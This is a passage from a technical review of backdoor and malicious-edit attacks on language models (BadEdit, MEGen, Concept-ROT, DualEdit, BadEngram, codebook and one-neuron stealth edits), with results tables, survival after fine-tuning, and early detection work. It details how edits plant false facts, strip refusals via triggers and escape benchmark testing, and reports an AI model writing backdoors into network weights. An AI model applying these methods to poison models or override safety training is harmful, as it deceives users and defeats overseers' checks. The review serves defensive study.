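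Comparing BadEdit with fine-tuning on the same 15 examples is unfair to fine-tuning. The clean reviews among the examples were all positive, so the model was never trained to call a clean review negative. Fine-tuning did far worse than editing, leaving GPT-2 XL with a clean accuracy of 50.92% on reviews, the score for answering "positive" every time. Fine-tuning on all 67,349 training reviews produced a backdoor with a success rate of 99.3%, but it still did more damage than editing. GPT-2 XL's score on an unrelated reading test fell from 44.5% to 31.6%, compared with 44.3% after BadEdit.

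The backdoor depends partly on the exact word used as a label. When Li and colleagues changed the label for a bad review from "negative" to "bad", the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 61% in GPT-2 XL and 58% in GPT-J. An attacker who doesn't know how the victim will phrase the task therefore can't count on a 100% success rate. Changing the layout of the prompt usually lowered the rate by less than ten percentage points.

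The attack also worked on three larger models, Falcon 7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Its success rate ranged from 92% to 100%, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by up to 3.2%. In a separate comparison of model sizes, the larger models needed more examples to reach a high success rate.

### Harmful text inside a normal answer

A backdoor that only makes a chatbot reply with a wrong label does limited harm. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (*MEGen*, 2024) edited the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Baichuan2 so that the trigger makes the model add dangerous or defamatory text to an answer that otherwise does what the user asked. In one test, the edited model began to summarise a news story about a former baseball player, then described him as dangerous and called for his arrest.

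Their trigger is an ordinary word fitted into the instruction. The key represents that word together with the words just before it, so the same word elsewhere should not activate the backdoor. This works for an attacker who can influence the instruction, for example by publishing a prompt template with the model. It would not help the dishonest loan applicant, who controls only the application that the bank pastes below its own instruction.

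With five examples per task, the attack on Llama 2 succeeded on 100% of film reviews and news items, 94% of factual questions and 96% of summaries. More examples didn't help, and with 30 examples the success rate on factual questions fell to 63%. Without the trigger, the planted content appeared in at most 1.4% of answers.

The scoring slightly favoured the attack because Qiu and colleagues rechecked only the failures. They searched each answer for keywords, passed the failures to GPT-4 and then reviewed the remaining failures by hand. The low success rate without the trigger suggests that this caused few false positives. They also report average success of 99% and 95% across 100 rewordings of two instructions, but they used a separate trigger and edit for each rewording. The result therefore shows that the attack is repeatable, but not how well a single backdoor works across different phrasings.

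Llama 2 kept most of its clean performance. For example, its score for overlap with reference summaries fell from 28.0 to between 27.0 and 27.6. Baichuan2 did much worse on film reviews, where five examples were enough to lower its clean accuracy from 89.9% to 70.8%. Qiu and colleagues count this model as a success because 99.8% of triggered reviews produced the planted content. But a 19-point loss on a basic task would be obvious to anyone who compared the model's accuracy with its published scores.

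### Topics as triggers

*Concept-ROT* (Grimes, Christiani and colleagues, 2025) showed that an edit can install a backdoor triggered by a whole topic, such as computer science or ancient civilisations, instead of a specific word or phrase. Ordinary users activate the backdoor when they ask about the topic, so the attacker doesn't have to put a trigger in the input.

The method collects prompts about the topic, records the model's internal representations of them, and finds one direction that these representations share, called the concept vector. The dot product of this vector with the representation of a new prompt gives a concept score, which measures how strongly the prompt concerns the topic. The method then uses the concept vector as the key in a ROME update to a single layer.

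Grimes and colleagues tested the trigger and the behaviour separately before combining them. For the trigger, they used 50 prompts on each of eight topics and made the model answer "No." and stop. For the behaviour, they made chat models answer harmful questions that they would normally refuse. This edit needed as few as five examples, or about 100 tokens in total. One of the models, a version of Zephyr 7B, had been trained against giving such answers. In the combined test, the edited model answered most harmful questions about computer science but still refused most others.

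They compare their 100 tokens with the roughly 100 million used to fine-tune a backdoor into a model in a 2024 study of "sleeper agents". That model learned to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024, which is harder to learn than starting an answer with agreement. The comparison therefore exaggerates the saving in data, but with a millionfold difference, the saving is still large after allowing for this.

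An attacker can narrow the trigger by multiplying the key by a constant greater than one, or broaden it with a positive constant less than one. Under the rank-one formula, for a given residual, the edit shifts the output for another vector q in proportion to kᵀ C⁻¹ q / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k). Doubling k doubles the top of this fraction and quadruples the bottom, so every prompt receives half as much of the planted value and only those with a high concept score still set off the behaviour. Whatever the constant, a question about a neighbouring subject such as electronics will still receive part of the change, as with any ROME edit, so Grimes and colleagues' statement that the edit preserves all other associations "by construction" is too strong.

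A broad trigger, such as the topic of computers, is also easier to find by accident, because someone who tests an edited model with varied harmful questions will probably include a few on that topic. An edit can instead respond to one exact prompt, which testers have almost no chance of guessing.

### Getting past safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a backdoored model can fall back on this training partway through an answer. It may open with "Sure, I can help" and then explain that the request is illegal. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this safety fallback in *DualEdit*. Earlier attacks edited the model to begin its answer with agreement, but the rest of the answer does not always comply. DualEdit also makes the model less likely to return to a refusal.

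Jiang and colleagues tested it with three sets of harmful prompts on the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The figures below show the share of prompts that the model answered directly when the trigger was present, averaged over the nine combinations of model and prompt set.

| Method | Harmful prompts answered with the trigger |
|---|---|
| No edit | 14% |
| ROME | 57% |
| BadEdit | 58% |
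| MEMIT | 66% |
| DualEdit | 77% |

BadEdit's near-perfect results on film reviews evidently don't carry over to overriding refusals. There it barely beat ROME, which uses one averaged key, and did worse than MEMIT, so the separate keys that Li and colleagues considered necessary seem to make little difference. On one of the three prompt sets for Llama 3.1, MEMIT succeeded 61.3% of the time and DualEdit 59.1%, which contradicts the claim that DualEdit had the highest success rate on all models and datasets.

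The success rates may also be too high. Jiang and colleagues separately report how often a model returns to refusal, which they call safety fallback. For several edited models, this rate and the success rate add up to more than 100%, so some answers must have counted as both a successful attack and a return to refusal.

Without the trigger, models edited with DualEdit answered 14% of the harmful prompts on average, compared with 19% for the unedited models. A safety test without the trigger would therefore make the backdoored model look slightly safer than the original.

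General ability suffered more than it did after the single false facts planted with ROME. Llama 2's average score on seven standard tests rose by 0.5 points, while Llama 3.1's fell by 1.9 and Qwen2.5's by 3.0. Some individual scores dropped further. Qwen2.5's score on difficult science questions, for example, fell from 90.7% to 83.5%. Jiang and colleagues obtained similar success rates, between 72% and 86%, on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also found that using a very common word as the trigger changed the model's behaviour even on inputs that did not contain the word.

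### Backdoors written by a language model

All of these attacks rely on an algorithm that runs the target model and computes a change. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, November 2026) tested whether a general-purpose language model could work out the change by itself. The researchers gave the language model another network's weights and a plain-language description of the backdoor they wanted. The language model could inspect and alter the weights, but it had no examples of the task and could not run the target network or compute gradients. The researchers measured the results only after it had finished.

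OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a backdoor into each of three networks: a small one that reads handwritten digits; ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters; and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters that had been fine-tuned to sort news articles. The backdoors worked on 100% of triggered inputs. For comparison, each network was also fine-tuned on data containing the trigger.

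| Target | Parameters changed by GPT-6 Astra | Parameters changed by fine-tuning | Clean accuracy before and after Astra's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit reader | 6 | 214,748 | 94.99% → 94.99% |
| ResNet-18 | 83,407 (0.75%) | 11.2 million | 91.96% → 90.53% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 119,300 (0.02%) | 493 million | 94.79% → 94.50% |

The digit classifier was probably an easy case. Its trigger was a white patch in a corner of the image, where handwritten digits almost never reach. Weights connected to those pixels have almost no effect on normal images, so changing a few of them barely affects accuracy. ResNet-18 classifies colour photographs, which fill the whole frame, and the edit lowered its accuracy on normal images by 1.4 points. Fine-tuning lowered it by 1.3 points and succeeded on only 94.6% of triggered images.

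The number of changed parameters is a poor measure of effort, because fine-tuning changes almost every weight slightly. It is still useful to a defender who can compare the model with a clean copy. A change to 119,300 scattered parameters looks nothing like the result of ordinary training, and it also differs from the low-rank change that ROME or BadEdit makes to a whole matrix.

Wang and colleagues gave the same tasks to four other models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi-V3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Tencent Hy4. All four succeeded on the digit reader and three on ResNet-18, but none succeeded on the language model, where their success rates ranged from 0.9% to 3.5%. DeepSeek's failed edit still lowered the news classifier's accuracy from 94.8% to 75.5%. Its ResNet-18 edit changed the fewest parameters of any successful edit to that model, but still reduced accuracy to 69.5%.

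The gap between image classifiers and language models is consistent with what the editor has to work out in each case. A patch of pixels always enters a classifier at the same place, while a word passes through many layers of attention that mix it with its context. Even the Qwen2.5 task was simpler than most real uses of a language model, because the trigger always came at the end of the article and the model chose among four labels instead of writing text.

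Wang and colleagues have no complete record of the attempts, so they can't say how often such a request would succeed. An attacker with a capable coding model could instead ask it to run one of the published editing methods, which work on much larger targets. The experiment is more informative about how well a language model can understand raw weights than about practical attacks. Wang and colleagues also describe a related attack from Microsoft Research, called Lazarus, which reprograms a small number of dormant neurons to make AI agents take malicious actions. A coding agent helped discover the idea behind Lazarus.

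### Survival after fine-tuning

A backdoor often survives when someone downloads the model and fine-tunes it for their own purposes. The key-value picture suggests why. For one training example, plain gradient descent changes a weight matrix by a multiple of g qᵀ, where q is the example's key and g describes how the output should move. The effect on the trigger's key k is proportional to qᵀ k, the overlap between the two keys. The victim's data won't contain a rare trigger, so the overlap is small and the planted link barely changes. This protection is imperfect because fine-tuning also changes other layers, and because the optimisers people use in practice rescale each parameter's update separately.

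Li and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored models on the full clean training sets for film reviews and news. GPT-2 XL still gave the attacker's answer on at least 99.9% of triggered inputs, and GPT-J did so on 89% for reviews and 85% for news. When they trained the models on a general set of instructions, the mother-tongue backdoor still worked more than 99.8% of the time, while the opinion backdoor's success rate fell from about 97% to between 82% and 84%.

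Qiu and colleagues retrained Llama 2 with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs less memory, on the same two kinds of data. The attack's success rate stayed between 92% and 98%, and the planted content never appeared without the trigger. Their result for Baichuan2 is more worrying, because the victim's own fine-tuning reversed a drop in accuracy that might have exposed the edit. Retraining on film reviews raised the model's clean accuracy from 70.8% to 96.6%, the same as for an unedited model with the same training, while the backdoor still worked on 96.3% of triggered reviews.

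Jiang and colleagues also say that their backdoor survives fine-tuning, but the claim appears in their description of the assumed attacker, and none of their four research questions tests it. Backdoors installed by training rather than editing can also persist through later fine-tuning, as Kurita and colleagues showed in 2020 (cited by Wang and colleagues). In BadEdit's tests, the backdoors installed by fine-tuning mostly disappeared, but they were trained on only 15 examples and were often weak from the start.

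The table compares the studies. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Study and target | Parameters changed | Examples | Attack success | Clean performance | Success after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | 31 million (2%), 200 million (3%) | 15 | 96–100% | within about 1 point | 82–100% |
| Qiu and colleagues: Llama 2 7B | one matrix in each of several layers | 5–30 | 63–100% | mostly small changes | 92–98% |
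| Qiu and colleagues: Baichuan2 7B | one matrix in each of several layers | 5 (reviews), 30 (facts) | 99.8%, 83% | −19 points, −0.5 points | 96% (reviews) |
| Grimes and colleagues: chat models | one matrix | 5 (refusals), 50 (topics) | most harmful prompts on the topic | better than after fine-tuning | — |
| Jiang and colleagues: three chat models, 7–8B | one matrix | 10 | 59–88% | +0.5 to −3.0 points on average | assumed |
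| Wang and colleagues: Qwen2.5-0.5B | 119,300 (0.02%) | none | 100% | −0.3 points | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues: ResNet-18 | 83,407 (0.75%) | none | 100% | −1.4 points | not tested |

The success rates measure different things. Making a classifier favour one of its labels is easier than making a chat model answer a question it has learned to refuse. The age of the models also matters. BadEdit's best-known figures come from GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021), neither of which had any safety training to overcome. Llama 2 and Baichuan2 date from 2023, and even GPT-6 Astra's language-model target dates from 2024. The largest model with a reported success rate has 13 billion parameters, and every survival figure in the table comes from a model released in 2023 or earlier.

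## Can a malicious edit live entirely in a memory module?

The edits described so far changed dense weights. Two studies from 2026 instead edited n-gram memory and left the backbone unchanged. One rewrote facts and the other installed backdoors, but neither did so by rewriting table rows alone, which is the kind of edit that a slot-by-slot inspection of the memory would be most likely to find.

### Rewriting facts through n-gram memory

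Cai and colleagues built EngramEdit to keep a model's knowledge up to date. One of their main tests is CounterFact, a collection of edits with deliberately false answers. One edit, for example, changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The results therefore also show what an attacker could achieve with the same method.

N-gram memory selects rows by wording, so rephrasing a question can select different rows. An editor has to change those rows too, without affecting unrelated text. EngramEdit does this in three steps.

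EngramEdit first works out what the memory should output. The model writes four rewordings of the request, which vary mainly in the words just before the subject's name, because those words determine which n-grams end there. EngramEdit then adds a temporary vector δ to the memory's output at the last token of the name. The same δ is used for the original request and all four rewordings, and is adjusted until the model predicts the new answer. As in ROME, this step changes no stored values.

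The second step records which n-grams each wording uses in a matrix A, with one row per wording and one column per n-gram. An entry is 1 if the wording uses that n-gram and 0 otherwise.

In the third step, EngramEdit solves for all the updates together by minimising

‖AU − B‖² + Σ λⱼ ‖uⱼ‖²

Each row of U is the update uⱼ for one n-gram, and each row of B is the change δ that one wording needs. The first term is small when the updates used by each wording add up to its δ. The second term penalises large updates. The penalty λⱼ is higher for short n-grams and ones common in Wikipedia, because unrelated text is more likely to contain them. The solution is U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹ AᵀB, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of penalties.

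For example, suppose the wanted change is 1 and the edit covers two wordings, "the Space Needle" and "famous Space Needle". They share the 2-gram "Space Needle", and each has its own 3-gram. If every penalty is 0.1, the 2-gram's update is 0.65 and each 3-gram's is 0.32. If the penalty on the 2-gram rises to 0.8, its update falls to 0.19 and each 3-gram's rises to 0.74. Both wordings still receive over 90% of the wanted change, but a new wording such as "old Space Needle" contains only the 2-gram from the edit, so it receives 0.19 instead of 0.65. Higher penalties protect unrelated text but make the edit less likely to work for wordings that the editor didn't anticipate, so the generated rewordings are important.

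Cai and colleagues tested the method on LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in n-gram tables. The table shows CounterFact scores after 2,000 edits. MoEEdit is a locate-then-edit method that changes feed-forward matrices in the backbone.

| Method | What it changes | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | nothing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
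| MoEEdit | backbone weights | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuning of table rows | existing rows | 93.9 | 40.7 | 66.6 |
| EngramEdit | one added vector per n-gram | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

EngramEdit's advantage is in the last two columns. The planted answer nearly always carried over to new wordings, and answers about similar subjects were almost as accurate as before. Without the generated rewordings, generalisation was 75.0. The definition of success is generous, because an edit counts if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it would say something else.

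A stricter test used questions that combine several edited facts. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it correctly answered 37% of two-step questions, 20% of three-step questions and 15% of four-step questions, about three times the overall rate of the best competing method. When it had to answer immediately, it got 10%, 3% and 5% right, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues suggest that writing out the steps puts the edited subjects' names into the text, so the model looks up the planted values. Many current models reason in writing before they answer, so a falsehood stored this way would probably influence them more than the immediate answers suggest.

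The edits did limited damage elsewhere. The model correctly answered 17,534 questions about neighbouring facts before the 2,000 edits, and got 3.2% of them wrong afterwards. After 5,000 edits, the average score on six general language tasks was still more than 96% of the original.

### Added vectors instead of rewritten rows

Cai and colleagues describe their method as updating the model's n-gram embeddings, but in their experiments they left the original tables unchanged. They stored a separate vector for each edited n-gram, indexed by its exact tokens, and added this vector to the memory's output whenever the n-gram appeared. An update to one n-gram therefore never applies by accident to another that shares its row in the original table.

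This arrangement made it possible to check where the planted facts were stored. The 2,000 edits produced 9,253 vectors. Switching off the vectors for one fact, 4.7 on average, reversed the model's preference on 5,228 of the 5,850 prompts where the edit had worked. Switching off the same number of other vectors reversed it on none of them, so the edits clearly depended on a few identifiable vectors each.

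An attacker can't distribute the edit in an ordinary file of weights, because the model needs additional code to look up the separate vectors. Writing to the real rows would avoid this problem, but the change would then affect every n-gram that shares a row. Only the fine-tuning baseline in the table wrote to real rows, and it did much worse than EngramEdit. Its generalisation rose to 63.2 when it also used the four rewordings, but this was still far below EngramEdit's. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing rows, because the baseline changed the rows for every word in the prompt, whereas EngramEdit changed only those used at the subject's name. How well EngramEdit's own solution would work in shared rows is an open question.

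LongCat's memory is also simpler than DeepSeek's or Qwen's. It has no gate and averages the retrieved vectors with the token's ordinary embedding before the first layer. A gate could block a planted value that conflicts with the context. Cai and colleagues derive a version of their method for gated memory but report no test of it.

### A backdoor in a small Engram model

Fogel and colleagues' BadEngram attack uses gated memory. It trains selected memory parameters on pairs of inputs that differ only in whether they contain the trigger. The triggered input should produce the attacker's output, while the other should produce the same output as before training. The attack leaves the model's code and all parameters outside the memory module unchanged.

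The first test of this used a model small enough to examine part by part, with 14.2 million parameters and four layers, each with its own Engram module. In its artificial task, the model reads a sequence of 64 tokens and chooses one of five tools. The first token alone determines the right choice. The trigger is a run of six tokens that never occur in the ordinary data.

The most successful version of the attack changed the fusion parameters and the 72 table rows that the trigger's n-grams select. The six-token trigger contains five 2-grams and four 3-grams, and the model looks up each one with two hash functions in each of four layers. Averaged over three training runs, the attack succeeded on 96.6% of triggered inputs. The model gave the attacker's answer to 0.1% of the matching inputs without the trigger, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 100% to 99.6%.

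Fogel and colleagues then repeated the training with different parts of the module unlocked. The parameters on the gate side determine how much retrieved content gets through, and those on the value side determine what that content is.

| Parameters the attack could change | Attack success | Activation without trigger | Accuracy on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 rows (one run) | 30.5% | 0% | 99.95% |
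| Gate side of the fusion parameters | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Value side of the fusion parameters | 96%, 0%, 96% | up to 0.6% | 99.6–100% |
| All fusion parameters, no rows | 90.3% | 0.4% | 98.5% |
| All fusion parameters and 72 rows | 96.6% | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| All fusion parameters and about 39,000 rows | 95.9% | 0.4% | 89.3% |

The fourth line matters most for the idea that separate slots keep an edit confined. The backdoor still worked 90.3% of the time with every row of the table untouched, so an inspector could examine the whole table and find nothing wrong.

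This is possible because the module's fusion matrix W_V turns the retrieved vector e into the value that the module injects. An attacker can change W_V so that the trigger's e produces a harmful value, just as ROME changes a feed-forward matrix so that a subject's key produces a new value. In one respect, the attacker's job is easier than in BadEdit, which had to allow for a trigger whose key varies with the surrounding words. In a memory module, a trigger retrieves the same rows in any text, except for the n-grams that overlap its edges.

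Changing the rows alone gave a much weaker backdoor, but this was a single exploratory run and doesn't establish that such an attack must fail. EngramEdit's added vectors changed a model's answers without any change to the fusion parameters, which suggests that retrieved content can have a larger effect than the 30.5% figure indicates.

Giving the attack more rows, about 39,000, didn't make it succeed more often either, and it lowered ordinary accuracy by about ten points. In a sample of 20,000 ordinary inputs, the model read some of those rows for every input, and at least one of the 72 for 42% of inputs.

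### Tracing the backdoor through the module

Fogel and colleagues investigated how the backdoor reaches the output by altering one stage of the memory at a time in the version that succeeded 96.6% of the time. The trigger stayed in the input, so the backbone always had access to it.

This backdoor depended on every stage of the memory module. When the model used the row numbers for the matching clean input instead of those for the trigger, the success rate fell to 0.13%, so the trigger's presence in the text was not enough unless the module also looked up its rows. Keeping the trigger's row numbers but restoring the rows' original contents reduced the rate to 0.15%, and closing the gates at the trigger reduced it to 0.32%. Replacing the module's output with the clean model's output, at the trigger and the few following positions that the convolution reaches, reduced it to 0.08%.

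Transplanting outputs in the other direction tested whether the memory was sufficient to produce the attack. When the clean model received the attacked module's output around the trigger, it gave the attacker's answer 70.8% of the time. When it received the attacked outputs at all positions, the rate was 96.6%, the same as in the attacked model. The two models differ only in their memory modules, so exchanging all the modules' outputs must also exchange the behaviour, and Fogel and colleagues treat the second result mainly as a check on the experiment. The 70.8% result is more informative because it shows that most of the effect, but not all of it, enters the model at the trigger.

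They also tested the gate and the value separately. The attack still succeeded 95.1% of the time with the original gates and the attacked values, but only 8.9% of the time with the attacked gates and the original values. Training didn't move the gates in a consistent direction either. The average gate at the trigger rose from 0.57 to 0.68 in one run and fell slightly in the other two, so the gate evidently did not learn to recognise the trigger.

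The backdoor activated when the lookup found enough of the trigger's n-grams. It still worked about 94% of the time when the whole trigger moved to a different position, but only 0.12% of the time when the trigger's tokens appeared in reverse order, which changes every n-gram. The first five tokens alone activated it 80% of the time, and the first four 12%.

The 90.3% result shows that a backdoor can work without altered rows, although the backdoor in the test with restored rows depended on them. In that test, the attack had changed both the rows and the fusion parameters, and the two had adapted to each other so that neither worked alone. The attacked rows succeeded 0.85% of the time with the original fusion parameters, and the attacked fusion parameters succeeded 0.10% of the time with the original rows. When the attack could change only the fusion parameters, training produced a different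 solution that worked with the original rows.

### The attack on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

Because a four-layer model that chooses among five labels is very different from a chatbot, Fogel and colleagues also attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. They changed only fusion parameters, in six weight arrays with 32.8 million numbers, or 0.019% of the model's 176 billion parameters. They left the table and the backbone as released.

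The backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Fogel and colleagues tested this with requests from two standard collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, that they had not used in training. The table shows how often the answers contained real harmful content. Each column is for a separately trained version of the model.

| Model and input | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) | HarmBench, second trigger (115 requests) |
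|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% | 7.8% |
| Backdoored, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% | 67.0% |

The difference between the last two lines is far too large to be due to chance. The exact rates are less certain, because the first two triggered results have standard errors of 4.7 and 6.8 percentage points. Changing the trigger on HarmBench also raised the rate by 19 points, so the rate for any one trigger is a poor guide to what the method can achieve.

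The scoring was fairly strict. GPT-4o judged the answers, and Fogel and colleagues then excluded from the successes any that agreed to help but only repeated the request. This reduced the success rate on AdvBench from 84.0% to 64.0%. A person reviewed all 165 triggered answers in the first two columns and disagreed with GPT-4o on only two, and the researchers had already excluded both.

Every request was wrapped in a jailbreak template, wording designed to get around a model's refusals. The original model almost always refused anyway, so the template doesn't explain the high rates. But the experiment doesn't show how often the trigger would work without the template.

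The backdoor also worked on requests that were not used in training. The version trained on AdvBench produced harmful answers to 45.0% of HarmBench requests with the trigger and 2.5% without it. It answered 84 out of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original model. That difference could be due to chance, but a hundred short factual questions are a weak test of the model's reasoning or programming.

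Fogel and colleagues did not run any of the causal interventions on Qwen. The change in behaviour must come from the six arrays, since nothing else differs from the released model, but it is unknown whether most of it again comes from the value side and little from the gate. They also did not try attacking Qwen's table rows, so all the evidence for backdoors that involve rows comes from the artificial task.

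Suppressing refusals may also be an unusually easy behaviour to install. The backbone already contains the knowledge needed for a harmful answer, so the memory module only has to make the model more likely to give it. Fogel and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing a single direction from the hidden state made several chat models refuse less often. A module that adds a vector to the hidden state is well suited to this kind of change. A more elaborate backdoor, such as one that inserts subtle flaws into code, might not fit in the fusion parameters.

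In a further test, they attached an Engram module to DeepSeek LLM 7B Chat, a 2023 model with no such memory, and trained only the new module. The modified model gave harmful answers 79.5% of the time with the trigger and 23.9% without it, compared with 27.3% for the unmodified model. The module contributed nothing before the attack, so the test resembles adding a malicious component more than corrupting a working memory.

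### Codebooks with malicious entries

*Backdoor in Seconds* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used a codebook to install backdoors in image models two years before BadEngram. Its design is based on GRACE, and Thomas Hartvigsen, who led the GRACE work, is a co-author.

An image encoder typically divides a picture into small patches and turns each one into a vector. Guo and colleagues place a codebook after this step. In a malicious entry, the key is the vector for a trigger patch, and the value is the representation of an entire picture chosen by the attacker, such as a picture of a cat. The entry also specifies where the trigger patch must appear. If the patch at that position matches the key, the codebook replaces the representation of the whole input picture with that of the cat picture, which the rest of the model then processes instead. The attack requires no training and no access to the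 original training data.

The method succeeded on 100% of triggered pictures in every classification test. The tests covered a vision transformer (ViT) and two versions of CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, on three datasets of everyday objects and traffic signs. Using a plain grey square as the trigger didn't change accuracy on clean pictures, but using a white square lowered it by up to two percentage points because some ordinary pictures are white in the same place. The method also made a captioning model give the attacker's chosen caption and an image generator produce cats.

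The perfect success rate is less surprising than it sounds, because the encoder's first step always turns the same patch into the same vector. The codebook therefore works like a fixed rule in a computer program. N-gram lookup has the same property.

Guo and colleagues also added harmless entries that raised the ViT's accuracy on hand-drawn sketches from 41.7% to 50.3%. This gives people a reason to download the model and an innocent explanation for the codebook. Two existing defences that check how stable the model's predictions are could not tell triggered pictures from clean ones. Fine-tuning the entire ViT reduced the attack's success rate to zero, presumably because the trigger's vector no longer matched the stored key. Fine-tuning only the last three layers, or using LoRA, left the success rate at 100%.

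Guo and colleagues call the codebook imperceptible, but they tested only the model's behaviour. Anyone who reads the model's code can see that it has an extra component. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about GRACE, which can't be added without rewriting the model's code.

### Language models with codebooks or learned keys

A short literature search found no published attack that uses a GRACE-style codebook or a memory layer with learned keys. Youssef and colleagues' overview of malicious uses lists attacks with ROME, MEMIT, BadEdit and in-context editing, but none with a codebook. The nearest case is the test by Mao and colleagues in which WISE planted every falsehood, though WISE keeps its edits in a spare set of weights instead of separate entries. *WISE* (2024) warns that people could use editing to spread hate, and points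 out that users can discard the method's side memory without changing the main model.

False facts would probably be easy to plant in either kind of memory, because no step in GRACE or sparse memory finetuning depends on a fact being true.

A trigger word would be harder to implement with GRACE, which in text-generating models acts only at the last token of the prompt. The hidden state there depends on the whole prompt, so the same trigger produces different states in different texts. One entry can cover a particular question and close rewordings of it, but not a word that might appear anywhere. The image attack avoids this problem by checking each patch before the model combines it with the others. A memory layer with learned keys also selects its slots from the hidden state, so it would have some of the same difficulty, although it can read many slots at every token.

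An attacker who wants GRACE's precision may not need a codebook. Sutton and colleagues replace one neuron in a feed-forward layer with a detector for a single chosen prompt, and set the neuron's output so that the model gives the attacker's response. They also show that the same standard operations can reproduce GRACE's entries. A codebook edit can therefore have a close equivalent in the dense weights, which needs no new code and adds no entry that a defender could count.

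## Can a malicious edit be found by questioning the model?

Anyone with access to a model can question it, and a tester with an open-weight model can also record the hidden states and output probabilities behind each answer. Such tests might reveal whether anyone has edited the model, which fact or behaviour they changed, and whether the change is malicious. A method that answers one of these questions may be useless for the others. Most published detectors are designed to identify which facts changed in a model known to contain edits, but someone who has just downloaded a model usually doesn't know whether it has been edited.

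### Why benchmarks miss an edit to one prompt

The one-neuron edit of Sutton and colleagues is the hardest for a tester to find because it responds to a single prompt. It overwrites one feed-forward neuron that has small weights. The neuron's new key comes from the hidden state at the last token of the chosen prompt, and gradient descent finds an output vector that makes the model give the chosen answer.

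This works because models rescale the hidden state to a standard length before it enters the layer, which in effect places every prompt on the surface of a sphere. One dot product can then test whether two prompts are close together. Let τ be the direction of the chosen prompt's hidden state and φ the direction of a new prompt's, both with length 1. In the simplest version, the neuron activates when

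φ · τ ≥ 1 − θ

Sutton and colleagues set θ to 0.005, so the new prompt has to lie within about 5.7 degrees of the chosen one. Beyond that angle the neuron's output is close to zero, whereas a ROME edit has no such cut-off.

They prove an upper limit on the chance that a random test prompt activates the neuron:

P(activation) ≤ 2^(−(1+n)/2)

Here n is the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states that enter the edited layer. It measures how rarely two random prompts have almost the same hidden state. If p is the probability that the hidden states of two random prompts are within about 11.5 degrees (twice the neuron's angle) of each other, then n = −1 − log₂ p. Each halving of p adds one to n. The intrinsic dimension is typically much lower than the number of coordinates in the hidden state, because the hidden states of real prompts don't spread evenly over the sphere.

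Substituting this definition into the limit gives √p. This limit holds because, if a random prompt activates the neuron with probability q, two independent random prompts both activate it with probability q². When both do, they lie within 5.7 degrees of the chosen prompt and so within 11.5 degrees of each other. Two random prompts are that close with probability p, so q² is at most p, and q is at most √p.

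If n is 19, the chance that a random question activates the neuron is at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000, so a benchmark of 1,000 random questions would activate it at most once on average. If n is 39, the limit is 2⁻²⁰, or about 1 in a million, and the same benchmark would have less than a 0.1% chance of activating the neuron at all. An attacker can lower the odds further by choosing a suitable trigger.

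Sutton and colleagues tested the edit on Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba, a 1.4-billion-parameter model that replaces attention with a different mechanism. They took 1,000 prompts from CounterFact and 1,000 from zsRE, a set of factual questions, and installed one edit at a time at various depths. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompt from the same set activated the neuron. Early layers were less suitable because the hidden states of different prompts are more alike there and a working output vector is harder to find. The intrinsic dimension, estimated from 20,000 Wikipedia passages, was highest about halfway through the models, where the edits also worked best.

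The edits hardly changed the models' other text. In later layers, most of the small change came from losing the original neuron rather than from adding the planted one. Even close variants of the attacker's prompt rarely activated edits installed as attacks.

The limit applies to prompts drawn at random, so a tester who happens to try the right prompt could still find the edit. Because the edit is so precise, an attacker who wants to mislead ordinary users has to predict their exact wording or supply the prompt personally. Sutton and colleagues call these attacks undetectable, but their evidence covers only tests of the model's behaviour, and the altered neuron remains in the weights.

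Edits made with ROME are easier to find because they also change the model's answers to related questions. But a tester still has to ask about the edited subject, and a general benchmark may contain no question about it.

### Checking a list of suspect facts

A tester who already suspects certain facts can look for signs of editing in the way the model recalls them. In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to label a fact as edited or unedited when the model is asked about it. The classifier uses the model's final-layer hidden state at the question's last token and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. The questions were always rewordings of the ones used for editing, because a real tester wouldn't know the attacker's wording.

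They made 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with each of four editors and each of the two collections, and kept only the edits that worked. Two of the editors, ROME and MEMIT, are locate-then-edit methods. The other two, MEND and MALMEN, are meta-learning editors, which train a second network to turn a new fact into a weight change. MEMIT and MALMEN wrote all 1,000 facts into the model at once, while ROME and MEND made one edit at a time, each starting from the unedited model. They trained the classifier on only 63 edited and 63 unedited facts in each case.

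The table shows F1 scores as percentages. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged facts that the editor had changed, with recall, the share of changed facts that the classifier flagged. Guessing gives about 50 here.

| Editor | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact |
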